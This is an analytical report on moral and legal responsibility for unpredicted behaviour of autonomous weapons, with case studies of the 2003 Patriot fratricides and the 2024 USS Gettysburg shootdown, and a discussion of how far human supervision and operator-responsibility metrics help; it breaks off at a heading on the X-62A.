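# Responsibility and institutional controls for unpredicted behaviour of autonomous weapons

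## What unpredicted behaviour is, and why responsibility for it is disputed

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Some air-defence batteries have worked this way for decades, firing on incoming missiles faster than a crew could. Newer drones search an area and strike whatever their software classifies as a target. The person who switches on such a weapon knows what it is for, but may not know which object it will hit, or when. Sometimes the weapon does something that nobody who built, approved or launched it had foreseen.

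Unpredicted behaviour is any action by an autonomous weapon that was not foreseen, whether it is harmful or useful and whether or not anything in the machine has failed. The measures defence organisations use to suppress harmful surprises (narrow orders, short missions, software that overrides other software) tend to suppress useful ones too. Armed forces also have a duty to control their weapons, but if they fulfil it and a weapon still kills the wrong people, it is far from clear who is responsible for the deaths, or whether anyone is.

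### Must an autonomous weapon be able to adapt?

Governments mostly accept that autonomy involves acting without human intervention, but they disagree about what else a definition should require, particularly whether the weapon must be able to learn or adapt. Taddeo and Blanchard (2022) compare twelve official definitions in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*. China's, from 2018, covers only weapons that nobody can stop once they have started and that learn from their surroundings "in a way exceeding human expectations". France expected in 2016 that such weapons would most likely learn for themselves, and concluded that they would be unpredictable. The definition from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the laws of war, covers any weapon that can select and attack targets without human intervention,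 whether or not it learns or behaves unexpectedly.

Taddeo and Blanchard object to demanding definitions of autonomous weapons because no existing machine meets them, so a government can renounce such weapons without giving up anything it has. Under their own definition, a weapon must at least be able to change its internal state without outside help, as an air-defence battery does when it switches from tracking an aircraft to engaging it. It may also be able to adapt by changing the rules that govern those transitions, as a system that learns in the field does, but this is not required.

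The broad definition works better for questions of responsibility, because a weapon can surprise its users without learning in the field. Even if engineers freeze a neural network (software that derives its rules from examples) before delivery, it can misread a scene unlike anything in its training data. A further distinction within the broad category may also be useful. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) proposes treating weapons that run on modern AI separately, partly because they may misclassify targets under unfamiliar conditions.

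Diplomats have leaned towards the broad reading. A group of governmental experts meets under the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. On 4 September 2026, the convention's 128 member states agreed on basic elements for a definition, according to Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026).

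### Malfunctions, known errors and surprises

People often say "the weapon went wrong" about three different kinds of event. One is a malfunction, in which part of the weapon departs from its specification, such as a failed sensor, a stuck fin or a coding mistake. Investigators can look for the faulty part and for whoever made or maintained it.

A weapon can make a foreseeable error that nobody prevented even when every part works. Suppose trials showed that a drone's camera misses people in heavy dust, and a commander sends it into a dust storm anyway. The drone then misses people, as the trials predicted. Self-driving cars are a civilian example. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI into Weapons*, reports that an analysis of crash data from San Francisco found four general crash modes, including missed detections. Anyone who builds a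 weapon on similar software has therefore been warned that it may fail to detect things.

An unforeseen action by a system working as designed is harder to deal with. In a hypothetical case, a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds something to attack) has software trained to recognise armoured vehicles. It classifies a tractor as armour and destroys it because the farmer has welded steel plate onto it to protect himself from mines. Every component met its specification, but the designers, testers and launching officer had never thought of armoured tractors.

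These categories overlap. A malfunction that nobody expected is also unpredicted behaviour. The same kind of event can also change category over time. The first armoured tractor was a surprise, but the second, a month later and after an incident report, is a foreseeable error. Whether a repeat counts as foreseeable therefore depends largely on whether an armed force investigates incidents and circulates its findings.

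### Two kinds of predictability

A weapon can be highly consistent and still do things its users did not expect. Technical predictability is how consistently a system performs as it did in the past and in testing. Operational predictability is how far people can anticipate what it will do in the particular place and time of its use. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), gives the example of an autonomous drone that maps a network of tunnels. Even if the drone is exceptionally reliable, and so has high technical predictability, its users cannot say which way it will turn or how long it will stay below, because they do not know what is in the tunnels.

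An unexpected turn by a mapping drone hardly matters, because it only wastes some battery. But if the drone carries a warhead, anyone who does not know the tunnels cannot predict whom it will kill.

The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) distinguishes reliability, which measures how often a system fails, from predictability, which concerns how it will perform in a given circumstance. Predictability in the narrow sense is knowledge of the process by which the system carries out its task, and in the broad sense it is knowledge of the outcome. The ICRC holds that every autonomous system is unpredictable to a degree in the broad sense, because its environment triggers it. Machine learning adds unpredictability in the narrow sense. Better engineering can greatly improve a system's technical predictability, but it cannot tell an officer what the system will encounter.

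### Why testing runs out

Testing is unlikely to eliminate unpredicted behaviour because there are too many combinations of conditions to try. If a weapon's behaviour depended on twenty features of its surroundings, such as light, dust, jamming and the kinds of vehicle present, and each had only five settings, there would be 5²⁰ combinations, about 95 trillion. A simulator that ran a thousand of them every second would need about 3,000 years. Real conditions vary continuously, and an enemy will look for the combinations that the testers missed. Holland Michel makes the same point about edge cases that arise only when several unforeseeable circumstances coincide.

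Testers therefore rely on samples, which support only limited claims. Suppose a weapon completes 1,000 independent trials without an unwanted strike. If its true rate of unwanted strikes is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.003. At the usual 95% confidence level, the result is compatible with up to about three unwanted strikes per thousand uses. Even that figure assumes that the trials drew on the same mix of conditions as the war, which is the assumption most likely to fail. In a notice about its research on data problems, UNIDIR warned that autonomous systems cannot always be expected to perform as well in real use as they did in testing.

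Complexity can also cause unpredicted behaviour. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, describe hidden interactions, within a system or between systems, that create feedback loops no single component would produce. They add that redundant safeguards can make the whole more complex, or lead operators to trust the machine too much and oversee it less closely.

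In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues treat predictability as a spectrum and point out that hardware and software limit what even an unpredictable weapon can do. For example, a drone with fuel for 30 kilometres cannot hit a town 300 kilometres away. Commanders can tighten the limits further by restricting the task, area and duration of a mission, which the ICRC accepts as a partial remedy. Engineers can also test that a limit holds without testing everything the weapon might do within it. Run-time assurance applies this idea by having a simple system override a complex one near a safety limit.

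### Surprises that help

Whether an action was predicted and whether it did harm are separate matters. Four invented examples show the combinations:

| | Harmful | Useful |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicted** | A strike on an ammunition store breaks the windows of nearby houses, as planners had estimated. | A battery intercepts a rocket just as it did in trials. |
| **Unpredicted** | A munition destroys a farmer's armoured tractor. | A drone that loses its planned route to jamming follows a riverbed nobody had considered, avoids a village and reaches the right target. |

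The harm to the tractor and the useful approach along the riverbed can both come from the drone's ability to respond to circumstances that no programmer listed. Armed forces buy such weapons largely for that ability. NATO defines an autonomous system, in the wording that Taddeo and Blanchard collected, as one that follows an "optimal but potentially unpredictable course of action". An order confining the drone to its planned route would have spared a tractor in its path, but it would also have ruled out the approach along the river. Controls are worth having when they stop more of the harmful surprises than the useful ones, and counting accidents alone is not enough to judge this.

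Writers on blame mostly overlook the question of who deserves credit when unpredicted behaviour is useful. If no human deserves blame in the tractor case because no human foresaw the behaviour, it is hard to see who deserves praise in the riverbed case.

### The conditions for blame

Philosophers usually hold a person morally responsible for an outcome only if the person intended it, caused it by their decision, understood what would follow and what it would mean morally, and could have chosen otherwise. Blame for negligence does not require all four conditions. A careless driver does not intend to crash, but should have known that a crash was likely.

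Unpredicted behaviour mainly undermines two conditions for responsibility, intention and understanding. The officer who launched the munition that hit the tractor intended to destroy tanks, which does not mean she intended everything that followed. She also did not understand that a farmer might die, because she had no access to information that would have shown this. If she really had no way to know, she was not negligent either.

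Whether she caused the strike is more arguable. It would not have happened without her launch, so there is a causal link. But Spazian and colleagues observe that an order is less directly connected to its effects when a machine must take many complex steps to carry it out. Designers, testers and purchasing officials also contributed, each through a decision that looked harmless on its own.

The officer was still largely free to choose. She could have used another weapon or waited, unless a superior had ordered her to launch. Most attempts to establish responsibility start from the fact that, although she did not choose the death, she chose to use a weapon whose actions she could not fully foresee.

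### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), which concerned learning machines in general. He argued that people can fairly be held responsible for a machine only if they have control over it, which requires knowing enough about how it will act and being able to influence it. The manufacturer and operator of a machine that changes its own rules in use lose that control in principle, however diligent they are. In his view, society must then either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody can be held responsible for some of their actions under the traditional ways of assigning responsibility.

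Robert Sparrow applied the argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have signalled their surrender, and asked who would be responsible for this war crime. The programmers can answer that they disclosed the risk of wrong targets, and that an autonomous system by its nature makes choices they could not predict. The commander gave no order that determined the choice. Punishing the machine achieves nothing, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that fighting a just war requires someone who can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it, and that using these weapons is therefore unethical. His aircraft was much more independent than a munition that confuses tractors with tanks, and a critic can fairly say that the responsibility gap narrows as the machine becomes more like a tool.

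Many governments deny that there is a responsibility gap. Taddeo and Blanchard record Israel's position that humans always decide and that weapons are only ever "decided upon". The UN expert group affirmed in 2019 that humans must retain responsibility because accountability cannot pass to machines. This principle leaves open which human to blame and whether blaming that person would be fair.

A stronger reply is that failure in general is foreseeable even when a particular failure is not. Spazian and colleagues call this the "known unknowns" paradox. It may be impossible to hold people responsible for a harm they could not specifically anticipate, yet everyone knows that all autonomous systems sometimes fail, and this knowledge may itself be a basis for anticipating harm. On that reasoning, the officer did not have the kind of ignorance that excuses, because she knew there would be something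 like the tractor. The main question is how much this argument can establish. Applied strictly, it makes every user answerable for every accident, much as if anyone who drives were to blame for any crash, while a looser version only restates the duty to be careful.

The dispute over responsibility may also draw attention away from the accidents themselves. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) warned that debate about the responsibility gap does not capture the full scope for unanticipated, harmful failures. An army could find someone to blame for each failure without preventing further ones.

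### Kinds of responsibility, and the rules of war

Part of the dispute arises because "responsibility" has several meanings. Causal responsibility means having produced an event, so a storm can be causally responsible for damage. Moral responsibility makes a person an appropriate target of praise or blame. Legal responsibility depends on the rules of a particular legal system. A manufacturer may owe damages without being at fault, whereas criminal conviction usually requires a guilty state of mind, and commanders can be criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. Role responsibility is a duty that binds whoever holds a post. For example, the safety officer on a firing range must make sure the range is clear, regardless of his character or who loaded the gun.

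Duties of this last kind require someone to bring about or prevent something in the future, while blame and liability concern what has already happened. Someone who neglects such a duty is often to blame for the result, as when a safety officer skips his check and an injury follows. But an armoured tractor may injure someone even though everyone did the check, so blame for the injury cannot rest on a neglected duty.

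International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, imposes forward-looking duties on attackers. Distinction requires them to direct force only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if they expect civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage they anticipate. The duty to take precautions, in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take all feasible steps to avoid or minimise civilian harm.

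Each rule requires a judgement in advance, so unpredictability causes legal problems before anyone is hurt. An officer cannot weigh expected harm if she does not know what harm to expect. *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* (Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini, 2022) traces gaps in the accountability of commanders and operators to these demands of distinction and proportionality. Lawyers are still working out basic questions. The Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) opens with the question of whether an AI process can count as discriminating if nobody can explain its outcome.

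Suppose that a defence ministry took every reasonable precaution. It bought software that its engineers could inspect, tested it honestly, confined the mission to a small area where it expected only tanks, and kept an officer watching, but the munition still hit the tractor and killed the farmer. The death may then be an accident of war for which nobody is to blame. Or the ministry's care may reduce its blame but still leave it owing the family an investigation and compensation. A third possibility is that the precautions show only that the ministry behaved well beforehand, and somebody must still answer for a risk that the farmer never agreed to run. Armed forces, courts and treaty negotiators all face the question of whether performing the duty to control a weapon settles the responsibility for what it does, reduces it, or leaves it unchanged.

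## The Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two aircraft from their own side, a Royal Air Force Tornado on 22 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. Soldiers were at the controls both times and could have prevented the launch, so the shootdowns bear on whether a human supervisor is enough to stop a highly automated weapon from hitting the wrong target.

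### How a Patriot battery decides to fire

A Patriot battery has a radar, launchers and a truck-mounted control station, where two soldiers watch the sky on screens. Software classifies each object the radar detects and marks it with a symbol for its type, such as aircraft, ballistic missile or anti-radiation missile. Anti-radiation missiles home in on radar transmissions, so they threaten the battery itself. A battalion command post coordinates several batteries.

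In semi-automatic mode, Patriot does not fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it an autonomous weapon. Hawley is an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of experience with Patriot and similar systems. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's designers could accept a high risk of error because it would fire only in a nuclear war. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in crowded airspace where misidentification is much more likely.

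Before the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, Hawley and his colleagues found that its engagement rules were "brittle", meaning they handled unusual or ambiguous situations badly. Early guidance told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot had to engage Iraqi ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to work through each step. Hawley thinks the war left the Army complacent. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning against routine use of the automatic mode, but it had no effect.

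In 2003 the automatic mode did what the Army wanted it for. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight successes and one probable success. The batteries were not assigned to shoot at aircraft, but they could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles.

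### The Tornado

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a public summary of the RAF board of inquiry, a Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when its radar tracked the jet, which had just begun to descend towards the base. The descent matched the flight profile that the software used to recognise anti-radiation missiles. The battery also sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, a coded radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically, and received no reply, which was itself one of the signs of a hostile missile.

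The screen then showed an anti-radiation missile coming directly at the battery. The crew had about a minute to decide. The track met every criterion and the rules of engagement allowed self-defence, so they fired. Their missile struck the Tornado at about 18,000 feet in the early hours of 23 March, local time, and killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

The board concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most probably a failed power supply, and that the crew did not know about it. Ground staff had tested the transponder before take-off and the navigator had checked his switches, but certain power failures triggered no warning in the cockpit. The transponder should have answered an encrypted query called Mode 4. Coalition aircraft also carried a simpler, unencrypted code, Mode 1, but nobody had loaded its codes into the battery's equipment.

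The battery also had limited information because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and it could contact battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The board calls this "autonomous" operation, which here refers to the unit working largely alone, not to the weapon's automation. The board thought that a crew with a fuller picture of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose transponder was not working. Waiting would probably also have prevented the error, since the software would have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

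### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a further check before any launch. According to Hawley, they had batteries put their launchers on standby but leave the automatic engagement mode on. The system could still choose targets but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

Ten days later, two F/A-18s were flying back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk past Karbala, in central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes the summary of the inquiry that US Central Command, the headquarters running the war, released twenty months afterwards. One Patriot battery reported an incoming missile, and the battalion command post designated the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, also detected a missile and concluded that the missile was aimed at it, and each report made the others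 look more reliable.

The screens appeared to show a real attack. Unnamed Army sources told Riggs, a television reporter who had travelled with the battalion before the shootdown, that the screens showed a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on the battery's own position (*Blue On Blue*, 2004). One more key press would have shown whether the object was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but nobody had time to check.

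According to Hawley, when impact seemed seconds away, the tactical director at the command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant the batteries to prepare, but they were in automatic mode, and the first launcher to become ready fired at once. The director either did not know which mode they were in or forgot it in the rush. Because of the standby rule, which commanders had introduced to prevent another accident, an ordinary order to prepare had the effect of an order to fire. The missiles destroyed the jet and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

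What the radars had detected remains uncertain. In its summary, Central Command says the operators mistook the F/A-18 for a missile but does not explain how. Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference between radars, which would mean there was no object behind it. On his account, the Patriot interceptor's own seeker searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist and found White's jet nearby. Investigators would normally settle the question from recorded data, but Riggs reports that none of the battalion's data recorders were working.

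### Causes and remedies

The inquiries point to six kinds of cause, each with a fairly specific remedy.

| Cause | What went wrong | Measure that would have addressed it |
|---|---|---|
| Classification criteria | The profile for anti-radiation missiles covered types from all over the world, and the Tornado's descent fitted it. | Narrower criteria based on the missiles Iraq had |
| Identification equipment | The Tornado's transponder failed silently, and the battery lacked Mode 1 codes. | An IFF check after every take-off, a cockpit warning for every type of failure, and a full set of codes in every battery |
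| Operating mode | An order to get ready caused a launch. | A separate command to fire, and a speed check before it |
| Communications | The battery that hit the Tornado had a poor link to its headquarters. | A data link as a condition of permission to fire |
| Training | Crews had practised firing quickly and had little practice with false alarms. | Exercises with ambiguous and false tracks |
| Airspace planning | Procedures for returning aircraft took no account of where Patriot missiles could reach. | Safe return corridors |

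Some of these remedies are official recommendations. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended the check after take-off and the new cockpit warnings, and the Defense Science Board recommended the corridors. The separate firing command is an inference from Hawley's account, and the requirement for a data link before firing is an inference from what the British board wrote about communications.

Any one of several measures would probably have saved the Tornado. The British board was confident that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement. A control therefore need not cover everything that might go wrong, as long as it reliably prevents one of the failures an accident depends on. When an accident depends on several failures, responsibility is also spread thinly, because each person who neglected a safeguard can point to the others who did the same.

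The soldiers who fired did not foresee hitting a friendly jet, so both shootdowns were unpredicted behaviour. But the Army as an institution had a good deal of warning. The Defense Science Board said the poor performance of Mode 4 was "not exactly a surprise", because it had shown up in many training exercises, and was puzzled that the problem never got enough support for a lasting fix. An internal Army document that Riggs quotes recorded false missile tracks at a Patriot battery in Jordan before the war, and added that nobody had told the units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. Riggs himself was in a Patriot command post in Kuwait when an employee of Raytheon, the manufacturer, burst in shouting "Don't shoot!" to save a Navy F-18. After the war, an Army investigator told Hawley that his 1992 paper had predicted everything that happened.

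Friendly aircraft so outnumbered enemy missiles that even a tiny error rate was dangerous. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of the campaign, while Patriot crews faced nine ballistic missiles. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 20,000 for a missile, an accuracy of 99.995%, it would have raised about two false alarms and nine real ones. Crews that fired at every alarm would have targeted friendly aircraft nearly one time in five. By Hawley's count, two of Patriot's eleven engagements hit friendly aircraft. A classifier with 99.995% accuracy could easily pass a test and still be unsafe where friendly aircraft far outnumber missiles.

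### What changed, and who was punished

After Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the US Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, withdrew their authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required specific permission for each shot. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives before a battery could get permission, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the war. Patriot shot down no more friendly aircraft in that campaign, partly because no more Iraqi ballistic missiles came. If one had, the restriction might have led to more deaths than it prevented. The Air Force still held the authority to fire when Hawley wrote in 2017.

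The Army later made less drastic changes. It added oversight to the chain of engagement decisions, put incidents like those of 2003 into its training, and taught operators to query the system's classifications. Perhaps most important, in Hawley's view, it accepted that the system is sometimes wrong. But it did not lengthen training much, and it kept moving soldiers to other jobs before they became proficient. Similar errors still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events did not follow the script.

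Hardly anyone was punished. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US investigators found no negligence by the crew that hit the Tornado, and that nobody was charged or disciplined. The F/A-18 case is less clear. Hawley writes that an Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight, but a Central Command spokeswoman told The Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted. Both accounts may be true if a senior officer rejected the recommendation. Central Command found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, but published no details.

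Hawley considers the reprimand unjustified because the crews did what the Army had trained them to do and the board judged them with hindsight. White's father, a former Air Force pilot, also said he did not hold the soldiers responsible, though he criticised the Army for failing to warn other pilots that friendly jets were appearing on Patriot screens as missiles. His distinction seems right, since the soldiers had seconds to act on misleading information, while the people who could have circulated the warning from Jordan had weeks.

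### Why a watching human was not enough

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for contrary evidence, or to discount that evidence when it appears. In the Patriot units, it was partly a result of policy. The Defense Science Board found that the operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This protocol and training made sense for heavy missile attacks, when hesitation is fatal, but were very poorly suited to a campaign with thousands of friendly sorties for every enemy missile.

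People are poor at supervising a machine that is nearly always right, so better motivation would not have solved the problem. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, described the job to Hawley's organisation as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". During the quiet periods, operators lose track of the wider situation, and over time they lose the skills they would need to take over. When something odd happens, they must first work out what the machine is doing and why. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever authority the crew has on paper. For about twenty years, American air-defence systems had been required to have "positive human control", a requirement similar to the one in the Pentagon's later rules on autonomous weapons. Nobody had defined the term clearly,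 and Hawley saw people treat the requirement as met if somebody was in the seat.

Adding more human operators helps less when they all rely on the same information. Suppose three operators each mistake a friendly jet for a missile once in a hundred times. If their mistakes are independent, all three will be wrong together once in a million times. But if they are looking at the same false track through the same software, they may all be wrong together about once in a hundred times. On 2 April, the crews of the two batteries and the command post were much closer to the second situation, and they took their agreement as confirmation that the track was a missile.

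In two other cases, Patriot officers held their fire when the system reported ballistic missiles. Riggs's sources told him that on the same night White's flight leader also appeared as a ballistic missile on the screens of a battery about 100 miles to the south. Its officers had orders to launch, but they were further from the apparent threat, so they used the extra time to examine the flight data and did not fire. The next day, the battery that had shot down White saw fifteen ballistic missiles on its screens at once and lost contact with its command post. It had authority to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did not use it. The tracks were probably friendly aircraft.

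These reports rest on anonymous sources. If they are accurate, human supervision worked when operators had time, a way to check the alarm, and a recent reason to doubt it. An armed force can supply the first two by design. The third is harder to supply, since here it came from a death, and a crew that distrusts every alarm will eventually ignore a real missile. Hawley does not want to abolish the automatic mode, because operators who insisted on approving each shot would be overwhelmed in a mass attack.

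### Are such accidents normal?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that technologies that are both complex and tightly coupled will produce serious accidents however carefully people run them. In a complex system, the parts interact in ways that operators cannot see or anticipate, so small failures can combine in ways nobody has planned for. In a tightly coupled system, there is no slack between the parts, so a disturbance spreads before anybody has time to work out what is happening and interrupt it. Perrow called the resulting accidents normal because they follow from the nature of the system, even if they happen rarely.

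Hawley regards the Patriot shootdowns as normal accidents, and the F/A-18 shootdown fits Perrow's theory well. A false track, a launcher on standby, an automatic mode and an ambiguous order, none of them disastrous alone, combined to kill the pilot within seconds. The accident also supports Perrow's claim that safeguards can themselves become sources of failure, because the standby rule was a safeguard that contributed to it. The Tornado shootdown fits less well, because anyone who checked could have seen the overbroad criteria, the missing codes and the missing radio beforehand. Calling it inevitable would understate the responsibility of those who did not check.

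In its 2016 paper on accidents, UNIDIR applied Perrow's theory to autonomous weapons in general. It expected many of them to be complex and tightly coupled, and concluded that teaming humans with machines would not by itself prevent unintended harm. It cited aerospace research in which greater autonomy sometimes increased the mental workload of the person in charge, who had to understand what the machine was doing before they could correct it.

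The best-known reply to Perrow comes from studies of organisations that run hazardous technology for years with very few accidents. Hawley cites Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, who call these high-reliability organisations and give examples such as air traffic control centres, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks. Their members stay wary during long periods of success, pay attention to small anomalies and try to catch errors before they grow. If such organisations can manage complex and tightly coupled systems, accidents depend more on management than Perrow allowed.

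By that standard the Patriot force failed, and Hawley judged that it was still failing in 2017. The force praised crews for executing drills correctly, and the false tracks in Jordan were the sort of anomaly that a wary organisation would have pursued. But there is some reason to doubt how far a missile unit could imitate an air traffic control centre. Controllers handle real aircraft all day and learn quickly from their mistakes, whereas a Patriot crew may serve for years without meeting an enemy missile, and the enemy chooses when and how to attack. Good organisation can probably prevent many accidents like the Tornado shootdown, but it is less sure to prevent those caused by a combination of circumstances that nobody has yet encountered.

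Perrow's theory also makes it clearer who is to blame under the "known unknowns" argument. The operator on duty when a normal accident happens is partly a victim of bad luck, but the people who chose to deploy the system in those conditions had notice of the risk.

### Measuring what the operator contributes

Governments often answer worries about autonomous weapons by promising that a human will make the final decision. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure how much that human actually contributes. Their measure concerns causal responsibility only. It is the share of the uncertainty about the system's actions that remains once one knows everything the machine has measured, inferred and selected:

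Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁ … Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

Z is the action that the human and machine carry out together. The Y terms are the machine's measurements, analysis and choice of action. H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory, defined for a variable X as H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). The vertical bar means "given". The score is 0 when the machine's processing completely determines the outcome and 1 when the outcome is independent of the machine.

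The formula becomes simpler for a weapon that labels each object as a target or not and leaves the decision to an operator. If Y is the label and X is the operator's choice, then:

Resp(Z) = H(X | Y) / H(X)

Take an invented operator who must approve every launch. The software examines 1,000 objects and labels 100 of them as missiles. The operator approves 95 launches, refuses 5, and never fires at any of the other 900 objects. The overall probability of a launch is 0.095, which gives:

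H(X) = −0.095 log₂ 0.095 − 0.905 log₂ 0.905 ≈ 0.453

Once the label is known, the only uncertainty concerns the 10% of objects that the software calls missiles:

H(X | Y) = 0.1 × (−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05) ≈ 0.029

The operator's responsibility score is 0.029 / 0.453, or about 6%. The operator must approve every launch, but anyone who knew the software's labels could predict nearly all of the operator's decisions. Douer and Meyer conclude that human responsibility is often low even when the human performs major functions, and that broad policies of keeping humans in the loop are therefore misleading.

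The measure, however, counts an operator's influence whether or not that influence is any good. An operator who tossed a coin over each of the 100 alarms, and fired at about 50, would score about 35%, far more than the careful operator. Someone who checked every alarm independently and found the software right would also get a low score. A low score therefore cannot show that an operator was careless, and a high score is not evidence of safety.

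It is also an average over many future decisions, so an inquiry cannot use it to determine how much one person contributed to one death. Douer and Meyer contrast it with an older measure that assigns an agent a responsibility of 1/(N + 1) for a particular past event, where N is the smallest number of changes to the situation that would have made the agent's action decisive. On Hawley's account, no missile would have hit White without the director's order to ready the launchers, so the order was already decisive, N is 0, and the director's responsibility is 1. Someone whose job gives him very little influence on average can be fully responsible, in this causal sense, for a single disaster. Douer and Meyer borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for a person in this position, who absorbs the blame when a system fails, much as part of a car absorbs the force of a collision.

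The model also assumes that operators are rational and know how accurate the machine is, that conditions do not change over time, and that stress and haste have no effect. None of these assumptions held in Iraq. The model treats an operator who must act to permit a launch the same as one who must act to stop it, because only the choice matters in the formula. The difference is large for a crew with a minute to think, since doing nothing prevents a launch in the first case and allows it in the second.

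The same researchers tested the model in two laboratory experiments, reported in *Theoretical, Measured, and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2021). Participants classified items with the help of automated systems of varying quality, and the model's predictions correlated strongly with both the participants' actual influence and how responsible they felt. The main exception was that participants who were bad at the task relied too little on a system that outperformed them. Patriot crews had relied too much on their system, after their institution had spent years teaching them to trust it.

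### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

Twenty-one years later, the US Navy shot down one of its own jets. The cruiser USS Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea, where Houthi forces from Yemen were attacking with drones and anti-ship missiles. Late on 21 December 2024 (GMT), the cruiser fired two missiles at F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier. The crew of one jet saw a missile turn towards them and survived by ejecting moments before it struck. The other missile passed about 100 feet from its target, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025).

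The causes resemble those of 2003. The cruiser's IFF system failed intermittently, and the sailors on watch did not know it was down. Link 16, the data network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had been out for about three hours that evening. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that observers aboard believed all friendly aircraft had landed, and that the two jets were labelled "unknown". The crew mistook them for Houthi anti-ship missiles. The battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes after someone radioed, "Stop shooting at us". The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group, which left little time to practise together.

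Automation contributed to the mistaken picture, but according to the investigation, the ship's captain made the decision to fire. The cruiser's Aegis combat system collects and displays information about surrounding aircraft, and The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes a Navy officer who said that the IFF problem involved a fleet-wide software flaw. The Navy says it has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis. Because a person decided to fire, the incident is poor evidence about weapons that select their own targets. It does cast doubt on the assumption that a human decision is a reliable safeguard when the person making it depends on a machine for nearly all his information.

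The reply to Perrow used aircraft carriers as one of its model organisations, and the Truman's deployment raises doubts about it too. In May 2025 the carrier lost a jet when an arresting wire, which catches aircraft as they land, failed. SeaWaves reports that the Navy blamed inadequate maintenance, low manning and insufficient training, among other things. Such reliability evidently has to be maintained, and months of combat can reduce it.

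The investigators judged the Gettysburg's captain more harshly than earlier investigators had judged the Patriot crews. They accepted that some of the problems were beyond his control, but found that he could have understood and reduced both the equipment faults and his sailors' lack of proficiency. They also found his decision to engage imprudent. The Navy removed him from command in January 2025. It says it also took action against the operators involved, but has not published what that action was. The comparison suggests that blame depended less on the degree of automation than on whether a person knew, or could have found out, that his information about the aircraft around him was unreliable. The same test applies to officers above the ship's captain. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote when he approved the findings that he had himself failed to assess the total risk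 building up in the carrier's group.

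## Learning software in the X-62A test aircraft

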